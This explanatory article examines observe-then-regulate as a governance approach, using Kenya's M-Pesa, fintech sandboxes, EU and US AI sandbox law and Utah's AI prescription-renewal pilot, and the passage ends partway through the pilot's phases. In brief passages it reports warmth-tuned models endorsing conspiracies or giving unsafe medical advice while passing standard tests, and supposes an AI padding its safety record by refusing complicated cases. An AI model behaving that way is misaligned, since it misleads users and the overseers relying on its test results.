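# Observe-then-regulate: letting a new technology operate under monitoring before writing rules, and what it teaches about AI oversight

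## The problem of regulating a technology before its effects are known

Under observe-then-regulate, a regulator lets a new technology operate under monitoring and later writes formal rules based on the results. Financial regulators have used this approach for mobile payments, and American road-safety officials have used it for driverless cars. Several governments now ask developers of artificial intelligence (AI) for disclosures and reports of failures while the technical rules are still unsettled.

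Regulators sometimes face a new product that no existing rule fits, as Kenya's central bank did in 2007 with M-Pesa, a service for sending money by mobile phone. A regulator in that position can ban the product, demand proof of safety before anyone uses it, ignore it, or, under observe-then-regulate, let it run and monitor it.

A ban deprives society of whatever good the product would have done and stops anyone from learning how it behaves. Requiring proof of safety first works when the regulator knows what to ask for, which it often does not with a new technology. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser, two scholars of technology governance, give an example in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*. In the early days of steam trains, officials feared that passengers would run out of oxygen at speeds above 20 miles an hour, and paid too little attention to boilers, which exploded.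 A railway of that time could have passed a breathing test and still killed people. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser also count ignoring the product as a decision, because the technology keeps spreading in the meantime.

By letting the product run and watching it, a regulator should learn what a ban or a badly aimed test could not reveal. But the product also spreads during this time.

### Collingridge's dilemma

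David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, he argued, society can change it easily but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Later the harms are plain, but by then "control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling observe in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, their 2018 review of his work, that writers on responsible innovation often cite this dilemma but engage much less with the rest of his argument.

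Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains why a technology's effects become known late. A new technology is still changing form, and its effects appear only after firms have built it into widely sold products and people have changed their habits around them. A prototype smartphone, for example, could not have shown how phones would affect driving.

Over the same period, a technology becomes harder to control as it gains users, investment and political support, a process called entrenchment. Collingridge thought that scale made entrenchment worse. He studied nuclear power, system-built tower blocks and the US space shuttle, which all needed long lead times, large units and a lot of capital. Projects like these can be cheap to run if the original decision was right, but they are slow and expensive to undo if it was wrong.

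Collingridge also described a trap for anyone who hopes to learn by watching, which he called the hedging circle. Energy planners forecast growing demand and, to be safe, build generously for it. Consumers then use more because supply is plentiful, and the forecast comes true. An observer who looked only at the record would conclude that the planners had been right, although their building had helped cause the growth. The same could happen with any technology whose makers expand ahead of the evidence, since heavy use would then look like proof of need.

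Experience shows that good regulation is possible, although the dilemma, taken literally, rules it out. American regulators began cleaning up cars only after millions of dirty ones were on the road, and on the whole they caught up. Parson attributes this to the familiar way the harm occurred. Even when an engine is new, the chemistry of its exhaust is known, so experts can predict much of the damage. Nuclear power and civil aviation lack that advantage, because their worst accidents are rare and have complex causes. But regulators have unusually strong control over these industries, because a limited number of competent operators run the systems, hardly anyone opposes strict safety in principle, and engineers can build in several layers of protection.

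Regulators have done worse where science had not yet found the mechanism of harm. Chlorofluorocarbons, for instance, were already in wide use when Molina and Rowland discovered in the 1970s that they destroy ozone. Regulators have also struggled where the harm depends mostly on how people use a product, and where one name covers a loose collection of different things. Parson puts AI in this last group, with synthetic biology and nanotechnology. He counts catching up late as a success only if the damage builds gradually and does not become irreversible.

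Collingridge wanted societies to prefer decisions whose errors can be discovered quickly and corrected at little expense, rather than rely on regulators getting better at prediction. He called the expense of correcting an error the "control cost". Where nobody could estimate it in advance, he favoured options with low fixed costs, because abandoning them wastes less money. He also advised keeping several technical options open, preferring many small units to a few large ones, and continuing to scrutinise technologies after they have become entrenched.

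Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge wanted outsiders to have a say but did not explain how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people would get any influence over the firms and ministries promoting it. A regulator who learns by watching faces this problem in practice, because somebody has to decide whose complaints count as evidence.

### The evidence dilemma in AI

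*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a similar bind for AI, which it calls the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to judge. A government that acts early may lock in rules that do not work or that do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which is part of a series governments started after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

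This differs from Collingridge's dilemma in that he worried about technologies becoming hard to change, while Bengio and colleagues also worry about rules becoming so. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser think people exaggerate the choice between acting and waiting, because legislators can amend a rule once they know more. But they concede that agreement on rules is hard to reach and that institutions prefer stability, so old rules tend to stay in place despite new evidence. Revision is therefore unlikely unless someone plans for it from the start. Rowell and Wiener propose roughly this, which they call adaptive regulation, in *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026).

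General-purpose AI can perform many kinds of task, such as writing text or computer code and operating a computer, and a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims or behaves in ways its developers did not intend. It can arise because training captures only part of what developers want. For example, they may train a model to predict the next word in a text when their real goal is a product that gives accurate and helpful answers. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. Leading companies have more capable models in-house than the public can use, so a regulator who monitors only public products misses the strongest systems. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes serious incidents in 2026 that arose in developers'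 own training and testing.

Evidence about a new technology's effects arrives slowly, partly because tests before release miss things. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as more reliable models on standard tests. This is one reason to monitor systems in real use. Developers also know things that regulators do not, including what data they trained on and which safety problems came up during development. Competition can discourage further testing, because a firm that delays a release may lose customers to one that does not.

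Major legislation usually takes years, while the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month. Some current rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by using more computing power each time someone runs it, which a training threshold does not count. A regulator who had watched for longer might have avoided that mistake. But while a regulator can learn about a payment service by observing it for a few years, the same period of observing AI covers several generations of models, and the rules will apply to a generation that nobody has observed yet.

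### The parts of observe-then-regulate

Observe-then-regulate is meant to let a regulator learn a technology's effects without giving up control over it. The regulator first grants provisional permission, which allows the technology to operate under conditions before specific rules exist and can be withdrawn. This may be a letter of no objection, which is a written statement that the regulator will not block the product, or a restricted licence, which limits the type of service, the number of customers or the length of time. Both appear in the World Bank's 2020 review *How Regulators Respond to Fintech*. The time between provisional permission and formal rules is the observation period.

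Caps of this kind mean that a failed product affects fewer people and that the firm has less to lose if the regulator closes it down. In Collingridge's terms, they keep the control cost low.

Monitoring means that the firm keeps records and sends them to the regulator, including a report when a failure or harm occurs, and that someone there reads them. The regulator then has to infer from the records how risky the product is, which is hard. Ten incident reports suggest a higher risk if the firm has a thousand customers than if it has ten million. No reports at all may mean that the product is safe, or just that too few people have used it for anything to go wrong. Parson warns that even decades with few deaths may not establish how risky a technology is when the danger is a rare catastrophe.

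A trigger is an event or measurement, named in advance, that obliges the regulator or the firm to act. Stock exchanges, for example, halt trading when prices reach a preset level, so nobody has to argue for a halt during a panic. A regulator without triggers has to decide whether to step in while under pressure from the users and investors who arrived during the observation period.

When the observation period ends, the regulator either writes permanent rules based on what it has learned or withdraws the permission. The World Bank insists that provisional approaches should not replace a permanent legal framework.

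Provisional permission differs from neglect only in that regulators monitor the technology, and the difference can be small. The World Bank's "wait-and-see" category includes regulators who follow a market closely while they build expertise, as well as some who do nothing. China's authorities took a wait-and-see approach to mobile payments from 2013. They tightened the licensing rules in small steps as the market grew, and in June 2018 they began to require all mobile payments to pass through the central bank's clearing system. The same approach to peer-to-peer lending in China ended badly.

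When a product needs approval before sale, as most medicines do, the firm must meet a set standard before the public can use it. Under observe-then-regulate, some of the public uses the product while the regulator is still working out the standard. Those users therefore bear part of the risk, which is a good reason to keep their number small at the start.

A permanent voluntary regime may have most of the same parts as observe-then-regulate, but no point at which anyone must write rules. In 2025 twelve AI companies published or updated Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, documents that explain how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Several of these contain "if-then commitments", which say that if a model shows a certain dangerous ability, the company will add certain safeguards. These commitments resemble triggers, but the company chooses the condition, runs the test and decides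 what follows. Bengio and colleagues found no established way for anyone to validate, before release, a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable. A few governments have started to write some of these practices into law, but the commitments do not oblige anyone to do so.

### Two questions

Whether observe-then-regulate suits a technology depends on whether monitoring reveals failures in time and whether the regulator can still act when it does.

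Parson treats knowledge and control as separate conditions because a regulator can do well on one and badly on the other, but timing connects them. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the capacity to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it, and stop or constrain what is happening while that can still change the outcome. A later warning may add to knowledge, but it does not give the regulator control in this sense.

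A trial small enough to keep a product easy to withdraw may be too small to reveal rare harms. Suppose a product seriously harms one user in 100,000. A trial with 10,000 users has about a 90% chance of showing no such harm. With a million users, the regulator should expect around ten cases, which is enough to notice, but by then the product is harder to withdraw because a million people have it and a company has built a business on it.

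Much therefore depends on reversibility, meaning how far people can cut back the use of a technology once it proves harmful. A regulator can order a company to switch off an online service. But some AI developers publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, so anyone can download and run a copy, and nobody can recall those copies. Monitoring may still improve the rules for the next model, but the regulator can no longer withdraw the one already released.

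## Letting a product run without rules: mobile money in Kenya

M-Pesa's customers do not need a bank account. A customer gives cash to an agent, often a shopkeeper who also sells phone credit, and receives the same amount of electronic money on their phone. The customer can then send it to a relative, who collects cash from another agent. Safaricom, Kenya's leading mobile phone company, launched the service in March 2007, more than seven years before Kenya had regulations for it.

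Vodafone, the British phone company that part-owned Safaricom, first used a UK government grant to test paying out and repaying small loans by phone. The system proved hard to connect to the lenders' own, so the team turned to money transfers, since Kenyans working in towns already sent money home. Only 19% of Kenyans had bank accounts in 2006, and the country had 1.5 bank branches for every 100,000 people, but more than half the population owned a phone or could borrow one. These figures come from the Alliance for Financial Inclusion's *Enabling mobile money transfer* (2010), a case study for a network of central banks. The Central Bank of Kenya worked closely on it, so it is partly the bank's defence of its own conduct.

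### The letter and its four conditions

Safaricom approached the Central Bank in August 2006. The bank had a general power to promote efficient payment systems, but nobody had tested whether this power covered non-banks. The bank had drafted a payments bill, but Parliament treated it as a low priority. In September the bank asked Safaricom for more information, and in December Safaricom sent a detailed risk management plan. Officials wanted to know whether M-Pesa was a banking business, whether criminals could launder money through it, and whether the technology was reliable.

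The first question was whether M-Pesa counted as banking, because only licensed institutions could take deposits. The Banking Act defined banking as accepting deposits, running current accounts, and lending or investing the money at one's own risk. In January 2007 the Central Bank's lawyers concluded that M-Pesa did none of this. Customers exchanged cash for electronic money of equal value and kept control of it. Safaricom would not lend the cash, and neither it nor its customers would earn interest. But customers could turn their electronic money back into cash at any time, which looks much like a deposit, and Kenya's banks later complained about this.

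The legal opinion relied on a trust account at a commercial bank. Agents paid their own money into it before they received any electronic money to sell, so Safaricom gave them no credit. A trustee independent of Safaricom controlled the account, and staff checked daily that its balance matched the electronic money in circulation. Safaricom could not spend the money, and its creditors could not claim it if the company went bankrupt. As the sum grew, the trustee spread it over several banks. Customers still had little protection if one of those banks failed, which *Enabling Mobile Money Policies in Kenya* (Muthiora, 2015) lists as an unsolved problem. That report was written for the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, and is generally favorable to how Kenya handled M-Pesa.

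Having no clear authority over the service, the Central Bank decided not to stand in its way. It would have been content to tell Safaricom that the payments law would apply once Parliament passed it. Safaricom wanted more certainty than that, because Vodafone had invested heavily, and in February 2007 the acting governor signed a letter of no objection. The letter set four conditions:

1. Safaricom had to protect customers against fraud, loss of money, loss of privacy and poor service.
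2. It had to take adequate measures against money laundering.
3. It had to keep proper records and give them to regulators in whatever format they asked for.
4. It had to obey existing laws on its dealings with agents and customers.

These conditions are broad, and none sets a trigger or deadline for the Central Bank to review its decision. Njuguna Ndung'u, the governor for most of the period that followed, called the approach "test and learn" in his account, *Regulation and Innovation* (2018). It was a form of observe-then-regulate in which the bank adjusted its requirements case by case.

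### What the Central Bank monitored

Safaricom sent the Central Bank monthly returns on the volume and use of M-Pesa. The first, in June 2007, showed 175,000 customers and 577 agents. By May 2008 there were 2.5 million customers, and by November 4.5 million. Officials also met the M-Pesa team regularly. Safaricom sought approval before each new service, so the Central Bank could refuse an addition without closing the whole service. During 2008 Safaricom added salary payments and school fees, and in October it asked to let customers buy goods.

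A customer could send at most 35,000 Kenyan shillings (about $450) in one transfer and 50,000 ($650) in a day. According to Muthiora, accounts also had a maximum balance, to discourage people from using M-Pesa in place of a bank. These caps limited what each customer could lose. Unlike many regulatory sandboxes, the Kenyan arrangement did not limit how many people could join, so total exposure grew as Safaricom signed up more customers.

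In 2008 M-Pesa still handled little money compared with other payment systems, according to Central Bank figures in the Alliance for Financial Inclusion's study.

| Payment system, 2008 | Value (billion shillings) | Transactions (million) |
|---|---|---|
| Large transfers between banks | 19,061 | 0.3 |
| Cheques and other clearing | 3,746 | 16.3 |
| Cash machines | 382 | 77.9 |
| M-Pesa | 167 | 62.7 |

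M-Pesa carried about 0.7% of the value in this table but 40% of the transactions. The Central Bank was reassured by the small share of value, and it was right that a collapse of M-Pesa would probably not have brought down the banking system. But the share of transactions better indicates how many people a breakdown would have affected.

The Central Bank also had a Kenyan trust, Financial Sector Deepening, survey more than 3,000 M-Pesa users in September 2008. Over 80% were happy with the service. Users sent an average of about $25 at a time, twice a month. They complained mostly about agents running out of cash, and some reported network faults or attempted fraud. The survey left out people who had been put off M-Pesa entirely, but it gave the Central Bank information from the customers bearing the risk, not just from the company's records.

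### What the monitoring missed

In December 2008 the finance minister, John Michuki, publicly ordered an audit. "I don't know whether M-Pesa will end up well," he told reporters. Nothing in the monthly returns had prompted the audit, but banks had been lobbying against M-Pesa, which by then had more customers than all of them combined. They complained that Safaricom could use agents to take in and pay out cash while the Central Bank barred banks from doing the same. The banks had an interest in slowing a competitor, but the audit still exposed gaps in the monitoring.

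Before launch, the consultancy Consult Hyperion tested M-Pesa's encryption, security procedures and record-keeping, and M-Pesa passed. According to the Alliance for Financial Inclusion, the same firm had developed the software. A developer knows where to look for faults, but it also has reasons to think its own work is sound, and it may repeat in the audit an assumption that caused a mistake in the design. The Treasury cited this test as an external audit when it defended M-Pesa in January 2009, but Consult Hyperion, though a separate company from Safaricom, was not independent of the product.

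The Central Bank also had not properly examined whether people were using M-Pesa as a savings account. This mattered because the legal case for M-Pesa treated it as a way of moving money, not storing it. In the September survey, 21% of users said they stored money in M-Pesa. According to the Alliance for Financial Inclusion, the Central Bank commissioned an analysis of how long money stayed in accounts only after the minister's demand. That timing is not quite certain, because the table of results is dated September 2008. Muthiora also lists a report on idle balances among the monthly returns. If he is right, the Central Bank already had the data but had not studied it closely.

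The analysis found that about 60,000 of 4 million accounts had been idle for more than 30 days, with an average balance of 1,468 shillings, or about $19 (the case study misprints this as $2). The Central Bank found these figures reassuring, but a count of idle accounts leaves out anyone who kept savings in M-Pesa and also used it to buy phone credit every week.

After the audit order, officials also asked for information on how Safaricom handled complaints and for a comparison of M-Pesa's total value with that of the system for large bank transfers. They then made all of these checks part of routine supervision. Oddly, the checks had not covered complaints from the start, even though the letter's first condition was about protecting customers.

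The audit was partly the Central Bank's review of its own decision. In January 2009 the Treasury announced that M-Pesa was a low-value transfer service and broke no banking law. It relied on the Central Bank's earlier legal and risk assessments as well as the systems test. Michael Joseph, then Safaricom's chief executive, later recalled winning the minister over by using M-Pesa to pay the foreman on the minister's farm, which showed that the service was useful, though nobody had really disputed that.

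### From letter to law

After the audit, the Central Bank used the same letter as a template for Safaricom's competitors. Zain launched a service in February 2009, Essar Telecom followed in December, and by the end of 2010 Kenya had six mobile money services. Using one template made it easier to treat firms equally. Ezechukwu (2021), in *Regulating Innovation for Financial Inclusion*, warns that bespoke permission like this becomes expensive and hard to apply fairly as the number of applicants grows.

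Legislation moved more slowly. Kenya had no comprehensive law against money laundering until 2009, so for the first two years Safaricom's checks on customers and transactions were largely voluntary. The payments bill lapsed at the end of a parliamentary session before Parliament passed it as the National Payment System Act, No. 39 of 2011. The government did not announce its commencement until March 2014, and the Treasury issued the regulations on 15 August 2014, seven and a half years after the letter. By then Kenya had more than 26 million mobile money accounts, and 59% of adults used the service.

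The regulations mostly turned existing practice into law. Providers must keep customers' money in trust at a strongly rated bank and may not lend it, and the Central Bank has explicit powers to inspect them and enforce the rules. The regulations also added new protections, requiring providers to announce price changes at least seven days ahead and set up a complaints procedure. Muthiora notes that the Central Bank was keen not to disrupt existing providers, and phone companies did not have to move their payment services into separate companies. Because most adults relied on M-Pesa, the Central Bank would have found it hard to choose a different model even if the record had supported one.

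The informal method has since become part of Kenyan law. According to Ndolo, Wagacha and colleagues (2026), in *Fintech 2026*, the country's law on virtual assets (including cryptocurrencies) now requires letters of no objection in certain cases, such as when a firm that another regulator already supervises applies for a licence.

M-Pesa changed a great deal under its provisional permission. In 2012 Safaricom and the Commercial Bank of Africa launched M-Shwari, which offers savings accounts and small loans through the M-Pesa menu. A licensed bank holds the deposits, so the service is consistent with the original legal opinion, but it also shows that there was real demand for saving by phone. The bank bases its lending decisions partly on customers' phone use. Ndung'u has since warned that short-term credit of this kind can be abused, a risk that regulators reviewing a money transfer service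 in 2007 had little reason to consider.

### Safaricom's dominance

The monitoring focused more on whether M-Pesa was safe than on competition. Safaricom signed its agents to exclusive contracts, so a competitor had to find and train its own. The Central Bank chose not to intervene unless the market failed. The 2014 regulations banned exclusive contracts, but by then Safaricom had built the country's most experienced network of agents. The regulations allow providers to connect their services to each other but do not require it.

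Ezechukwu says that Kenya's approach gave Safaricom its dominant position. That seems too strong, because Safaricom already had a large share of phone customers, and Zain's first attempt at a competing service, also in 2007, failed. Still, Safaricom has a larger share of mobile money than of phone service. In March 2026 it had 89.1% of mobile money subscriptions and 68.9% of mobile phone subscriptions, according to the Communications Authority of Kenya's *Third Quarter Sector Statistics Report for the Financial Year 2025/2026* (2026). Techweez's *Mobile Money Accounts Hit 54 Million as M-Pesa Holds 88.8% Share* (2026) reports that its mobile money share had slipped to 88.8% of 54 million accounts by June.

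The total is no longer small. M-Pesa processed transactions worth about 41.7 trillion shillings in a financial year (The Star, *Kenya's mobile money hits 53.4 million accounts as agents, investments surge*, 2026). That is around 250 times the 2008 figure, though inflation explains part of the rise and the two counts may not cover the same things. In the six months to September 2026, the service earned Safaricom 100.1 billion shillings (allAfrica, *Ethiopia*, 2026), compared with 216 billion from all the company's services in Kenya.

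M-Pesa's dominance may not last. Kajilwa, in *Why banks are slowly winning the turf war against mobile money*, reports that mobile money transactions fell by 30% in 2025 as Kenyans moved away from services that go through agents. But a regulator who wanted to restrict M-Pesa today would still face one of the country's largest businesses and most of its adult population.

### Tanzania and Nigeria

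Tanzania took a similar approach to Kenya's, and mobile money grew very quickly there too. Muthiora credits the letter of no objection with helping similar services launch in the region. But the two countries came to treat customers' money differently. In Kenya, electronic money may not earn interest, and income from the trust accounts must go to charity or be used under trust law in consultation with the Central Bank. In 2014 the Tanzanian operator Tigo announced that, with the Bank of Tanzania's approval, it would share with customers the profits on its trust fund, which had earned $8.7 million by then.

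Nigeria wrote rules first. In 2009 its central bank published a framework that let banks and some other companies offer mobile payments but barred phone companies from leading a service. It argued that phone companies had no experience with financial regulation and could endanger the financial system. By 2014 it had licensed 21 operators, but in a 2016 survey 98.7% of respondents had never registered for or used mobile money, and 76% were unfamiliar with it. In 2018 the central bank conceded that restrictive policies had held mobile money back and created a way for phone companies to offer payments through subsidiaries.

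Many licensed firms in Nigeria could not afford to build a network of agents, and those that did start had little-known brands. Safaricom had a well-known brand and shops selling its phone credit across Kenya. Nigeria's exclusion of phone companies explains part of this difference, since they were the Nigerian firms with similar brands and outlets.

Ezechukwu draws on Evans and Pirchio's comparison of 22 countries. Mobile money took off quickly in eight of them, including Kenya and Tanzania, and seven of the eight did not restrict who could provide it. It failed in another eight, including Nigeria, and seven of those required banks to lead or take a large part. This is good evidence that shutting phone companies out tends to hold mobile money back. It is weaker evidence for waiting to write rules, because Nigeria could have published a framework in 2009 that admitted phone companies, and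 that might have worked well. The pattern also has exceptions. In Bangladesh, a bank-sponsored service succeeded with the support of the phone companies. In Pakistan, where phone companies could not offer payments directly, one bought 51% of a bank and built a successful service through it.

The Nigerian case does show how long a mistaken early rule can last. The central bank took nine years to reverse its ban, even though the market was visibly failing and Kenya offered a working alternative. The mistakes in Kenya's letter, such as not addressing exclusive contracts, lasted about seven years. Both regulators were slow to correct their mistakes, but Kenyans meanwhile had a service most of them wanted.

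### Why mistakes would have been cheap

Kenya's central bank was careful, but misjudging M-Pesa would also have done limited harm. In 2008 the average transaction was worth about $35, and the caps kept any one loss small. Losing a month's support could still badly hurt a family, but a fault in a few transfers would not have ruined thousands of people before anyone noticed.

Most failures were also easy to see. If a transfer did not arrive, the sender could find out with a phone call. Customers knew when an agent had no cash, and surveyors could ask them about it. Money laundering was harder to see because the customers involved do not complain. Customers also would not have noticed a shortfall in the trust account until too many of them wanted their cash back. For those risks, the Central Bank relied on Safaricom's own controls, the trustee and the daily reconciliation.

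The Central Bank also had only one company to deal with. All M-Pesa transactions ran through Safaricom's system, so officials could ask it for complete records and knew whom to order to stop. Chinese officials overseeing peer-to-peer lending had to deal with thousands of platforms. Safaricom had a phone licence to protect, and Vodafone worried that criminal use of the service would damage its reputation. Central Bank officials wondered in 2008 what would have happened if a less established company had applied.

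If the Central Bank had withdrawn its permission, the trustee could have paid customers back, because the account held a shilling for every electronic shilling they owned. Closing M-Pesa would therefore have been far less damaging than closing a lender that had already spent its customers' money. But closing it would not have restored the older ways of sending cash. By late 2008 M-Pesa had taken nearly all the money transfer business of the bus companies and the post office, and families who depended on money from relatives in town would have had to find another way to receive it.

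## Limiting who is exposed: regulatory sandboxes and Utah's AI pilots

Kenya's central bank capped the amount each M-Pesa customer could send but let any number of people join. A regulatory sandbox usually limits the number of people too, so a failure should hurt few of them. Selected firms test a product on real users for a limited time, under supervision and with some rules relaxed.

Sir Mark Walport, then the British government's chief scientific adviser, based the regulatory sandbox on drug companies' clinical trials, as Ahern (2025) recounts in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British financial firms, opened the first sandbox in 2016. By the early 2020s more than 70 jurisdictions had one, according to Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes*.

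### From admission to exit

An applicant to the FCA's sandbox has to meet five criteria. Its product must fall within the business the FCA regulates, be genuinely new, and offer consumers some benefit. The firm must also be ready to start testing and unable to test the product easily outside the sandbox. At first the FCA took applications in two batches a year. It received 146 applications in the first two batches and accepted 50, and 41 of those firms went on to test.

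The FCA gives a firm without a licence a restricted authorisation that covers only the test. For other firms, it can explain how it will interpret a rule, promise in writing not to take enforcement action while the firm keeps to the agreed terms, or waive or modify one of its own rules, though it cannot set aside an Act of Parliament.

The firm and an FCA case officer then agree how many customers to include, how long to run the test and what to measure. Tests have usually lasted up to six months. The cap on customers varies with the product, since a budgeting app can safely be tested on more people than a new way of investing savings. Customers should know they are taking part in a test, and the firm needs a way to compensate them. The firm also writes an exit plan so it can close the test at any point without leaving customers stranded. M-Pesa's trust account served the same purpose.

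At the end of the test, the firm reports its results and can then change the product, abandon it, or ask the FCA to lift the restrictions. The FCA's own review of the first year, published in 2017, found that about 90% of the firms that finished testing in the first batch were moving towards a wider launch. That could mean that the FCA chose firms well or that the tests were not very demanding. By comparison, only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval, although a drug has far more ways to fail than a payment app.

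### Evidence on what sandboxes achieve

The best evidence on effects comes from Cornelli and colleagues, economists who studied how entering the FCA's sandbox affected firms' fundraising. Because the FCA admitted firms in batches, the economists could compare a firm's fundraising before and after entry with that of firms that had not entered, or had not yet done so. Firms raised about 15% more capital after entry, and their probability of raising any rose by about 50%. The study suggests that investors found a firm easier to judge, and its legal position less uncertain, once it was in the sandbox.

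Comparing early entrants with later ones helps, because firms that win a place are probably stronger than firms that never apply. The comparison could still mislead if the FCA admits firms just as they are ready to grow. The bigger limitation is that the study measures investment, and a sandbox could raise funding by 15% without preventing any harm or improving any rule. Extra money may even make the regulator's job harder, because a firm with more investors is harder to shut down.

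There is little evidence on whether sandboxes improve regulation. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026) report in *MARLA* that Allen's 2025 review of a decade of financial sandboxes found little sign that the benefits to participating firms had spread to the wider regulatory system. They conclude that regulators have to set objectives in advance, keep negative results, report findings in a comparable form and have a way to incorporate them into the rules. Without these steps, what a regulator learns about one firm isn't used beyond that firm's case.

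Ahern adds that sandboxes take a lot of staff time and help only the few firms admitted. Policymakers disagree about whether sandboxes have increased competition. A regulator that runs one also has to help firms launch products while judging whether those products are too risky, and these two jobs can conflict.

### Europe's sandboxes for AI

Article 57 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires each member state to set up at least one regulatory sandbox, though companies do not have to take part. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but a later law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved it to 2 August 2027.

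A participating developer agrees on a plan with the national authority, then develops and tests its system for a limited time before putting it on the market. The authority may let the developer, which remains liable for any harm, test in real-world conditions. Small firms and start-ups take part for free. The developer leaves with an exit report it can show auditors.

Article 57 lists "evidence-based regulatory learning" among the sandboxes' aims. Kenya issued its regulations after M-Pesa had been running for seven years, but the AI Act's requirements already exist, so European regulators mainly have to learn how to apply them. Much of that is unsettled. For example, the Act requires high-risk systems to be robust, but there is no agreed score for robust enough, and an engineer may run a standard benchmark that a lawyer cannot connect to the legal duty. Watching a few dozen developers try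 to comply could show which requirements make sense in practice.

Researchers disagree about how far a European sandbox can relax the rules. Ahern says it cannot relax them, and that this is one reason developers may stay away. Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues say authorities may allow temporary exceptions, such as letting a developer complete its documentation in stages, if nobody's fundamental rights are at risk. Part of the answer is in Article 57, under which participants must still comply with the Act, but authorities cannot fine them under it if they follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith.

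Ahern sees two more reasons for a developer to hesitate. The developer has to show confidential material to a regulator, and finishing the sandbox does not give it a legal presumption that its system complies. If few developers volunteer, regulators will learn little. Developers that do volunteer may also look for the most lenient country. The European Commission responded in September 2026 by proposing non-binding common principles on sandboxes, which Divissenko (2026) discusses in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*.

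Sandboxes may also suit AI less well than finance. A firm testing a payment service can refund a customer who loses money, but a refund can't undo the harm from a wrong diagnosis, so an AI sandbox has to rely more on preventing harm than on repairing it. *Beyond the Sandbox*, by Giovana Carneiro of Brazil's National High Court, is a critical assessment of AI sandboxes and is listed in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Next Frontier*.

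### The SANDBOX Act

U.S. Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. As introduced, the bill would let AI companies ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive or modify federal rules that hinder them. A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it for a total of up to ten years.

Supporters argue that agencies wrote many federal rules before modern AI existed, so these rules can block useful products without protecting anyone. They say the country would lose its lead over China if approval were slow. Companies would still have to obey every law the government had not waived, and Congress would receive reports showing which rules to amend. This last point is, at least in principle, an argument for observe-then-regulate.

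Alvarez and Conner call the SANDBOX Act "an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation" in the Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*. Opponents also object to giving a White House office power over rules that belong to expert agencies. A health agency knows why it wrote a rule about medical devices, and an office charged with promoting technology has less reason to care about that reason.

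The length of the waivers is a serious weakness, even if one favors deregulation. In ten years a company could gain millions of users and a strong lobby, and Congress would then have to decide whether to take away something people relied on. An FCA test usually ends after six months, before any of that can happen. Supporters could fairly reply that six months is too short to build a business or to see slow harms. But that is a reason to run a longer test with few users, and the bill would not require companies to limit their users during the ten years.

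### How Utah relaxes a rule

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in May 2024, partly to find out which state rules need changing. The office runs a sandbox open to AI products in any regulated field, though most of its agreements so far concern health care.

A company starts by telling Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy which state rule blocks its product. If the office approves, it signs a "regulatory mitigation agreement" with the company. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency responsible for the rule must also sign, and the agreement changes only how the rule applies to that company. Changing the rule for everyone is still up to the legislature or the agency. An agreement may also offer smaller fines or time to correct a violation, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*. It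 initially lasts at most 12 months, and the office can extend it twice, by 12 months each time. The office can end it at any time for any reason.

Utah has relaxed a rule for Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions. State law allows only licensed people to authorise prescriptions, but the state's Division of Professional Licensing has agreed not to take enforcement action over the AI's renewals as long as Doctronic keeps to the terms of its agreement with the state. The division makes a similar promise to clinicians whose names appear on renewals that the AI handled. Patients keep their right to sue, and the office's prescribing agreements require companies to carry insurance or hold enough money to cover claims.

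The promise to clinicians is in tension with the office's public account. The office says that a licensed physician is accountable for every renewal and that physician licensing standards are unchanged. But in Doctronic's case, the licensing division has agreed not to discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber of something the AI decided. A patient could still sue the clinician, but the usual professional penalty is largely gone for the decisions the pilot is testing.

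Doctronic sends the office a report every month. It covers:

- how many renewals the AI approved and refused, and how often a physician who reviewed the decision agreed
- complaints, and any harm to a patient that the company learns of
- observations by the company's own physicians
- a random selection of cases with the patients' details removed

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) also requires a final report within 30 days of the end of the pilot. Counting refusals is sensible, because an AI could have an excellent safety record simply by turning away everyone with a complicated history. The weak point is detecting harm, because a patient who goes to hospital after a bad prescription renewal may never tell Doctronic. The office says it checks the key figures itself, and state law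 requires it to audit participants while an agreement is in force.

### Doctronic and the medical board

Doctronic signed in October 2025, and the service opened to patients in January 2026. Its AI can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. The patient proves their identity and photographs the label or bottle, and the system checks the prescription against a national database. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. If it finds a problem, it passes the case to a physician. The patient or pharmacist can also ask for a physician.

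The agreement originally had three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician had to approve each renewal before it went to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the AI could send the renewal directly and a physician would review it afterwards. After that, physicians would check 5 to 10% of renewals each month.

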